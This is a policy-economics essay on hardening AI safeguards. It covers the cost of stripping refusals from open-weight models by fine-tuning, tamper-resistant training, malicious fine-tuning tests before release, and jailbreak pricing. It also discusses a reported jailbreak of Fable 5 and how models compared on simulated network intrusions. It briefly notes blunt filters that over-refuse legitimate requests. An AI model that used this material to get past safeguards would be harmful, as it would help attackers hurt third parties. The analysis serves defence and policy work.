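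Sites that distribute models also have some control. Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that plenty of others remained. Removing a model keeps casual users from getting it. It doesn't stop someone who already has a copy and can rent processors, because a company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally see the prompts run on them.

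How much security a developer loses by releasing a model's weights depends on how secure the closed model was. The loss is large if only hours of expert work could break it. The developer loses much less present security if a random search could already break the closed model for under $300, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also loses the chance to improve that security later.

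### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge behind them is still in the model. One reply to the argument for caution is that developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that removing the refusals exposes little dangerous knowledge. AISI, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this in a 2025 study, *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but also discarded many harmless documents.

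Another defence is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and trains the model to withstand it. Researchers usually measure either defence by the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs to recover the dangerous ability. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the results so far and estimates that 10,000 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model cost about $200. The table applies that price, 2 cents a step, to each defence.

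| Defence | Fine-tuning withstood | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | A few steps | Under $1 |
| Tamper-resistant training (a method called TAR) | Hundreds of steps | $2–20 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens | $200 |

The $200 figure is plausible. Training on 300 million tokens would take one processor about 35 hours and cost $105, by the accounting used earlier for Ntais's attack model.

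Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report much higher figures, but Casper and colleagues found that no such method had withstood more than several hundred steps in outside tests. TAR was one of the five defences that failed in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

Filtering is an advance, but it has limits. It works best on whole fields of science and poorly on general tendencies, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. It may not suit cybersecurity at all, because attackers and defenders draw on the same knowledge. A model that knows nothing about biological threats can still answer questions about them if someone gives it a textbook. A light filter may also have no effect. OpenAI cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such cut.

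Any defence that relies on the cost of computing also weakens as computing gets cheaper. The essay on tamper resistance uses estimates that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year for the same money and that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 a year. Together, these would cut costs by a factor of 4.2 a year, or 74 over three years. To keep the cost of removing a defence above $10,000 for three years, the defence would have to cost about $740,000 to remove today. Even if only hardware improved, it would have to cost about $27,000, which is 137 times the best result so far.

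Larger models might be harder to retrain. The essay assumes that the cost of removal follows

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> × (*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>k</sup>

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the cost for a model with *N*<sub>0</sub> parameters and *N* is the size of the new model. A model with 700 billion parameters is 100 times as large as the one in the $200 estimate. To reach $27,000, *k* would have to be about 1.07, and to reach $740,000 it would have to be about 1.8. The essay's author knew of no published measurement of *k*. It could well be below 1, because larger models learn from fewer examples.

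These figures cover only computing. An attacker also needs suitable training data and enough skill to use it, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much of an obstacle the data is. Anyone planning a biological attack would also face laboratory costs, and $10,000 may be small by comparison.

### Models that are already public

Even if safeguards on open models are nearly useless, a particular release may do little harm, because attackers can use another model that is about as good. This is the marginal-risk argument, and it is strongest for models well behind the frontier. Withholding such a model barely hinders attackers but deprives honest users of its benefits.

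The argument can mislead when developers apply it one release at a time. If each new open model is 3 per cent better than the last at some dangerous task, no single release looks significant, but ten releases add up to a 34 per cent improvement. OpenAI's researchers gave the same warning when they assessed gpt-oss, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Open models also help defenders and researchers in ways that closed ones can't. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting with no data sent back to the developer, freedom to adapt a model to a task, and protection against a provider changing or withdrawing it. Open models can also be cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

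Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in and, according to F5 Labs, reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies have since signed a joint letter against broad limits on open weights. In it, they argue that defenders need abilities close to those of attackers, according to *開放權重之爭* (knightmare, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology site.

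Much of the research on hardening also depends on open models. Howe and colleagues needed the weights to measure how attack and defence costs grow together, and Chen and colleagues needed them to train models against prompt injection. Without open models, outsiders would know much less about which defences work. Openness also has a benefit unrelated to security. Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest case for openness is preventing a mass concentration of power.

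Some of these benefits also shrink as more open models become available. Researchers who already have a dozen gain less from another, unless it can do something the others can't.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how harmful a capable attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are weak evidence of how a model will behave after someone retrains it.

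The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from nothing. That budget is at least 2,000 times what it took to strip Kimi K2.5. The test had four steps:

1. They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability.
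2. They trained it further in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and separately in cybersecurity, on 264 hacking puzzles.
3. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level.
4. They compared them with the best open models of the time: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On a set of outside tests, the two models scored about the same. In cybersecurity, the retrained model did worse than o3 throughout and completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which a little extra training in hacking didn't fix.

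OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) applies these comparisons to the release decision by considering whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level and whether release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both and published the weights, since another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

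This is a much better way to decide on a release than counting refusals, because it tests the model that attackers will actually have and assesses both absolute and marginal risk. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model, which probably overstated its lead. But they acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get further.

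The method works only if the danger threshold is well chosen. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but didn't disclose them, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to that level.

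In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how that company decided to publish its Inkling models in July. The company asks whether a model is safe and whether the outside world is ready for it, and it favours widening access in stages. It is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

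Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. British and American government testers examined its hacking ability in the meantime. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for leading American models, according to Forkast. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The 11 days gave defenders little time to act on what testers learned before the weights were public.

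### A rule for release

A developer can compare the harm a release would add with the benefit it would add. For a given year, the added harm is

*A* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *D*

where *A* is the number of attackers who would use the model, *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance that each succeeds with it, *p*<sub>0</sub> the chance that each would succeed with the best alternative, and *D* the damage from one success. The alternative may be another open model or a jailbroken closed one. The benefit should likewise count only what honest users gain beyond their own best alternative. All the figures in this table are invented.

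| Invented figure | Model behind the frontier | Model at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success with the released model | 2.1% | 7% |
| Chance with the best alternative | 2% | 2% |
| Damage from one success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Added harm | $5 million | $250 million |
| Added benefit | $20 million | $100 million |

The developer should publish the model that is behind the frontier and hold back the one at the frontier, even though publishing the frontier model would bring five times the benefit.

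A developer can withhold a model's weights temporarily. AISI found that leading open models in mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. If the developer of the frontier model waits six months to release its weights, its users lose $50 million of benefit and the public avoids $125 million of harm. By then, defenders may have used the closed version to repair the flaws that attackers would have exploited, and a rival open model may be nearly as good. The figures would then be closer to those in the first column.

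A developer who compares an open model only with the best closed models will underestimate the harm it adds. Kimi K3 was well behind the American closed models, but GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested until then, had stalled at about step 11 of the same simulated attack. For an attacker who couldn't break a closed model's safeguards, Kimi K3 was a clear improvement on anything else available.

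Weak hardening also makes release look better. Suppose the frontier model stays closed but is so easy to jailbreak that attackers succeed with it 6 per cent of the time. Publishing the weights then raises their success rate by only one percentage point, which adds $50 million of harm, so the rule favours release. Hardening the closed model would be better, because it would prevent harm that the rule treats as unavoidable.

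Two developers who both plan to publish frontier models can make a similar mistake if each treats the other's model as the alternative and concludes that its own adds almost nothing. Together they would add the full $250 million. A developer should therefore count a rival's model as an alternative only once the rival has published it.

A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model could become should be more cautious about publishing the weights than about offering the model as a hosted service. Suppose the developer of the weaker model sees a 10 per cent chance that fine-tuning would make it as dangerous as the frontier one. The expected harm rises from $5 million to $29.5 million, which is more than the $20 million benefit, so the developer should not release the weights. If the model were hosted, the developer could correct a mistake within a month and limit the damage to about $21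 million. With published weights, the harm would continue at $250 million a year for as long as attackers had nothing better.

A worst-case fine-tuning test can settle the doubt before release. If the test were perfectly reliable, the model would have a 90 per cent chance of passing, and releasing it would then bring a net gain of $15 million. That makes the test worth up to $13.5 million to society, which is probably more than a test on the scale of OpenAI's would cost.

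## How much hardening is worth buying, and who should pay

An attacker who wants money will go ahead only if a breach brings in more than it costs. In the symbols used earlier for the cost of a breach, the condition is

*G* > *F*/*n* + *c*/*p*

where *G* is the gain from one breach, *F*/*n* its share of the cost of building the attack, and *c*/*p* the average cost of the attempts it takes. A leaky defence can therefore be good enough. The invented thief got past the safeguards once in every twenty attempts and still stood to lose an average of $50 on each breach.

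The prospect of losing money doesn't deter someone who wants to hurt people. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the militant group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Such attackers are limited by what they can afford. The invented attack cost $40,100 up to its first success, which would stop a saboteur with $30,000 but not one with $50,000. Any organised group could afford the $14,200 lower bound that Timm and colleagues calculated for the best-defended models. Hardening still helps against such a group, because skilled people are harder to find than money and a long search for a working attack gives the developer more chances to notice it.

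### What a capable model is worth to an attacker

The gain *G* grows with the ability of the model behind the safeguards. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the times and costs.

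| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the $168 excludes the cost of a jailbreak, which an outsider would also have to pay. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a real company would probably be harder to break into.

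Even so, the test gives an idea of what a jailbreak could be worth. If each compromised network brings in $5,000 and the jailbreak lasts long enough for 20 networks, an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra could pay almost $97,000 for the jailbreak and still make a profit. A jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got in, would be worth nothing for this purpose. Safeguards that made a jailbreak cost $20,000 would therefore be more than adequate for the older model but far too weak for the newer one.

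OpenAI seems to have reasoned similarly. It scaled up its testing of the safeguards when it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, which would reduce the attacker's gain, but Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers shouldn't rely on this for safety.

The fall in price from $429 to $168 matters mainly for small targets. A network worth $300 to a thief is profitable to attack only at the lower price, while a $5,000 target is profitable at either. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, describes how much ordinary security relies on "attacker scarcity". A company of 50 people rarely faces an expert intruder, however poor its defences, because the few experts have richer targets. Irregular expects cheap AI labour to end that protection. Its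 measurements are consistent with this, though less dramatic than AISI's. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard tasks against real software and hardware rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved a task at the highest level.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known answer to how much a company should spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their company protects one set of information against one threat. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the chance after it spends *z*. Let *L* be the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The company gains

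[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

and should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. One of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb study is

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (α*z* + 1)<sup>β</sup>

where α and β measure how productive the spending is. With α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the first $100,000 halves the risk and the next $100,000 only brings it down to a third of where it started. The best amount to spend is then

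*z** = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1) / α.

If a company is certain to be attacked, has an even chance of stopping the attack, and would lose $400,000 in a breach, its expected loss is $200,000. The formula gives *z** = (√2 − 1) × $100,000, or about $41,400, which is 21 per cent of the expected loss. Spending that much lowers the chance of a breach from 50 to 35 per cent, and the company's total expected cost, including this spending, falls from $200,000 to about $183,000. If it spent twice as much, a breach would be even less likely, but the total would rise to about $192,000.

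For both families of curves, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent. This limit doesn't hold for every curve, though people often quote it as a general rule. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by Willemson, constructs curves that satisfy all the original conditions but for which the best spending is almost 50 per cent of the expected loss. For example, if spending *z* dollars leaves (1 − *z*/200,000)<sup>2</sup> of the original risk, so that $200,000 would remove it completely, a company with an expected loss of $200,000 should spend $100,000. Without one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the best share can come close to 100 per cent.

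Several of the model's other assumptions fit AI assistants badly. It has no fixed costs, whereas a safeguard classifier needs a team and a training run before it can block anything. It also holds the chance of an attack constant, but Willemson notes that security spending can make an attack more expensive, and an attacker who finds it too expensive won't attack. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets, so their limit was never meant for an AI assistant that could help someone make a biological weapon.

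In their second family of curves, very weak systems are expensive to improve, so a company does best to spend nothing on them and concentrate on moderately weak ones. With the same α and *L* as before, the best spending is zero when *v* is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. An assistant with hundreds of known jailbreaks may be in the upper range, since closing a few of them barely changes the chance of a breach. Leaving the model weak could then be in its developer's own interest.

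### When other people bear the loss

*L* is the company's own loss, as Farrow (2016) describes it in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* for both the original model and its extensions. Counting only that loss is reasonable for a shop protecting its sales records. But when someone uses a jailbroken assistant to rob a pensioner or shut down a hospital, the victim may never have been the developer's customer, and the developer loses little unless a court, a regulator or its own users make it pay.

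The next table uses the same curve and the same 50% chance of a breach, but raises the total damage to $4 million and varies the share the developer bears.

| Developer's share of the damage | Developer's best spending | Chance of a breach | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | 50% | $2.00 million |
| 10% | $41,000 | 35% | $1.46 million |
| 50% | $216,000 | 16% | $0.85 million |
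| 100% | $347,000 | 11% | $0.79 million |

A developer that bears 10 per cent of the damage spends about an eighth of what would be best for society on hardening. One that bears 5 per cent spends nothing, although its expected loss is $100,000. Raising the developer's share from 10 to 50 per cent saves society about $607,000, and raising it from 50 to 100 per cent saves only $54,000 more. The exact figures depend on the curve, but diminishing returns make this pattern likely in general. A rule that makes developers pay for much of the harm could therefore achieve nearly as much as one that makes them pay for all of it.

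Developers also avoid some of the harm that hardening causes. Over-refusal mostly hurts users, so a developer that wants to look safe may choose a blunt filter that refuses legitimate requests. Developers harden too little overall because some of the harm from attacks falls on third parties, but they may still overuse the cheapest kind of hardening.

### The weakest link

So far the attacker has had only one model to choose from. With several, a profit-seeking attacker picks the most profitable. In an invented example, an attacker earns $5,000 per network with a leading model, at a cost of $500, or $3,000 with a less capable rival, at a cost of $50. The attacker uses the leading model. If its developer raises the cost to $2,500, the attacker switches to the rival, which now yields more profit ($2,950 against $2,500). If victims lose what the attacker earns, hardening has prevented $2,000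 of harm per network, and the other $3,000 is now done with the rival model. If the rival were just as capable, hardening would prevent no harm.

This weakens each developer's reason to spend. Suppose two equally capable assistants can each be made secure for $20 million, and misuse causes $100 million of damage through whichever is less secure. If only one developer hardens its assistant, it spends $20 million and the damage is still $100 million. If both do, they spend $40 million in total and prevent all the damage.

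*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes from this kind of reasoning that the whole industry's safety depends on its weakest frontier models. Attackers refused by one model plausibly try another, but FAR.AI didn't measure how many do. Some may settle for a less serious crime, or attract attention while looking for a model that will help.

Switching models seems easy for anyone with technical skill. FAR.AI ran the same toolkit against four companies' models, and the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. Hugging Face's investigators changed models during an emergency after their usual one refused to help, though the change took time. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes but took many hours to break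 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A criminal who could choose between them had little reason to spend the extra hours on the models that were harder to break.

How much harm moves to other models depends on what the attacker loses by switching. For a time, attackers lost little by switching between the leading companies' models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's model was the second to complete a simulated attack, after Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking in mid-2026.

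The Zero Energy results are evidence that hardening can prevent some attacks rather than just move them to other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship model in July, failed every attempt to break into the network, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. An attacker who can't jailbreak Astra and has to use a model only as capable as Sol would be unable to break into such a network. AISI hasn't yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so an equally capable substitute may already exist. For simple fraud, hardening one assistant probably moves most of the harm to other models. For attacks that only the newest models can carry out, it prevents the harm until rivals catch up, and defenders can use those months to repair the systems at risk.

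### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer can also lose a lot merely because others doubt its safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for trusted organisations. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

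Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* traces the order to a jailbreak, reportedly discovered by Amazon, that let Fable 5 search for security flaws, which its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how much this mattered. Anthropic says the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It also says the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over so narrow a jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

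Anthropic had a strong interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but outsiders could at least test its comparison with other models, whereas the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Still, the government had reason to worry even without showing that the jailbreak had done harm, because a safeguard had failed within days of launch on a task it was built to stop, and nobody could be sure that the next failure would be as narrow.

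The outage lasted 19 days. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's filters cost at most $60 million a year to run, so the outage cost more than a year of filtering if the two models earned over $3.2 million a day after running costs. Customers also lost access, including security teams that used the models for defence. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns, and released it generally 13 days later.

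Penalties on this scale give developers a reason to take third-party harm seriously, but they work well only if they increase with the severity of the failure. A developer that expects to lose its product over any jailbreak has little reason to pay for safeguards that turn universal jailbreaks into narrow ones. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to make that change.

The dispute led Anthropic to draft its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. It counts only what an attacker gains over existing tools, so the June jailbreak would score at or near the bottom if Anthropic described it correctly. This is a sensible way to measure the harm one jailbreak adds, but it brings the weakest-link problem into the ratings, because a jailbreak of a well-defended assistant scores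 lower when a badly defended rival already gives the same help. If every developer relied on such scores, they could all rate their own jailbreaks as minor because their rivals' assistants gave the same help.

A developer can lower the risk of such an order by delaying a model's release until its filters are better. The delay postpones the developer's revenue and makes its customers wait. The public benefits only while no rival sells an equally capable model with weaker filters.

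### A minimum standard

One developer's hardening is worth more when the others harden too, so the obvious remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. FAR.AI has proposed one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The list is the same 67 building blocks FAR.AI used for its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues say developers can pass by copying publicly described defences that several competitors already use.

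FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, use it to decide which models to test most closely, and refer to it in international negotiations. Procurement is the easiest place to start because it needs no new regulator, but it puts little pressure on companies that don't sell to governments.

The standard's main weakness is that it leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. A developer could train its model on the listed jailbreaks, pass, and still have a model that a persistent attacker can easily break. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that although failing shows a model lacks defences its competitors have, passing doesn't show that it is secure. Buyers may still read a pass as proof that a model is secure. A mandatory standard would also favour Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models already resist the listed attacks, over smaller companies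 that would have to pay for a filtering team out of much lower revenue.

A fixed floor will also become too low as models improve, because a jailbreak is worth more when the model can do more. FAR.AI plans to update its list of attacks, but adding attacks does not by itself set a higher bar for more dangerous models. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as capabilities grow. Setting the bar by capability would cost small developers less, because a company with a weaker model would need weaker safeguards.

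### Bounties and contests

A standard needs some measure of what an attack costs, but an unclaimed reward for breaking a model doesn't show that an attack costs more than the reward. Suppose a developer offers $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it. A tester who sees a 1 per cent chance of winning should value the prize at $150, which pays for an hour and a half of work at $100 an hour. The prize may have gone unclaimed only because few skilled testers tried for long.

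Skilled testers are in limited supply. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI for prompt injections against AI agents. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that testing agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If skilled testers are becoming scarcer, prizes will have to rise just to maintain the same amount of testing, so a higher prize won't necessarily mean a safer model.

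Rewards can also deter attacks directly. Someone who has found a jailbreak and cares only about money will report it if the reward exceeds what criminals would pay, after allowing for the risk of arrest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legal channel may be tempted by the black market. Rewards won't deter attackers whose goal is to cause damage.

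Most channels for reporting jailbreaks are closed or unpaid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a formal way to report them. Both pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but testers must be accepted and sign agreements that can keep them silent indefinitely, even about flaws the company has fixed. As a result, only one company may learn of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to everyone and lets researchers tell other developers, but it pays nothing. Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because it considers fixing them long-term work. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

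Developers have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since attackers can use a jailbreak published before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They also want developers to publish their grading rules and allow appeals to an independent expert. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could gain work from such a system, but that doesn't make the complaint about companies grading their own failures less valid.

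### Liability

Making developers pay for the harm their models help cause is the most direct way to close the gap between their losses and society's. In the earlier table, it would move a developer from the 10 per cent row towards the last one. It also works well when an attacker switches to a less protected assistant, because the developer whose safeguards failed is the one who pays.

It is difficult to prove that a model contributed to an attack, because a victim rarely knows which model the attacker used or whether the attack would have happened without it. No developer could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of damages is no greater for the worst harms than for any harm large enough to bankrupt the company. Liability can also discourage developers from learning about their own weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of risks "might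 later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and suspect that this is one reason companies leave jailbreak reports unanswered, though they offer no direct evidence.

Courts or legislators could reverse that incentive by treating an ignored report as worse than one the developer acted on. A minimum standard would help too, because a developer that failed to use defences its competitors already had would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care. Companies are already contesting liability rules. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start.

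### Shared attack data and identity checks

Developers could lower the cost of hardening by pooling the attacks they find. Once one company has paid to discover an attack, the others can train their filters on it at almost no extra cost. If five developers each spent $1 million finding much the same attacks, sharing could save up to $4 million. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged a sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it is unclear how much they use it. Each developer would like to receive more than it gives, and the one that searches hardest has the most to lose by sharing. Attackers would also have a strong reason to steal a pool of working jailbreaks.

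Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house to hold the data, grade reports and tell all affected companies at once. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs to ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 a group of American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. Unlike most software repairs, a patch for a jailbreak may leave close variants working, so the clearing house would have to check repairs as well as announce them.

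Identity checks raise the attacker's costs in a different way, by making each closed account expensive to replace. They also let a developer offer the same model with stricter or looser safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that approved security workers face fewer refusals. The June order showed how little developers can check in practice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would burden hundreds of millions of honest people and would not show what a person intends. Attackers would also move to providers that don't check, unless every provider of a comparably dangerous model had to. It makes more sense to check identity only for the few capabilities that most need it.

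### Public money

Public funding suits the parts of this work that benefit everyone and that no company can charge for. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, and the results are useful to rival developers, network owners and governments. A developer would pay only for the part that helped its own business, and it might not publish a bad result. The same is true of a clearing house and of research into how much protection each dollar buys.

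Public funding is much less suited to the running costs of a company's own filters. Taxpayers would be subsidising a product whose profits go to its owners, and the developer would have less reason to find a cheaper filter, as Anthropic did when its filters were expensive to run. If users and developers pay for the filters, the price of the assistant reflects more of its risks.

Governments could also recover the cost of shared testing from the industry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating developers fund the clearing house's rewards. A compulsory levy would be harder to avoid than a voluntary contribution, and it could rise with a model's measured capability for harm. Developers shouldn't choose the testers the levy pays for, because a tester who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to test that company's safeguards less rigorously.
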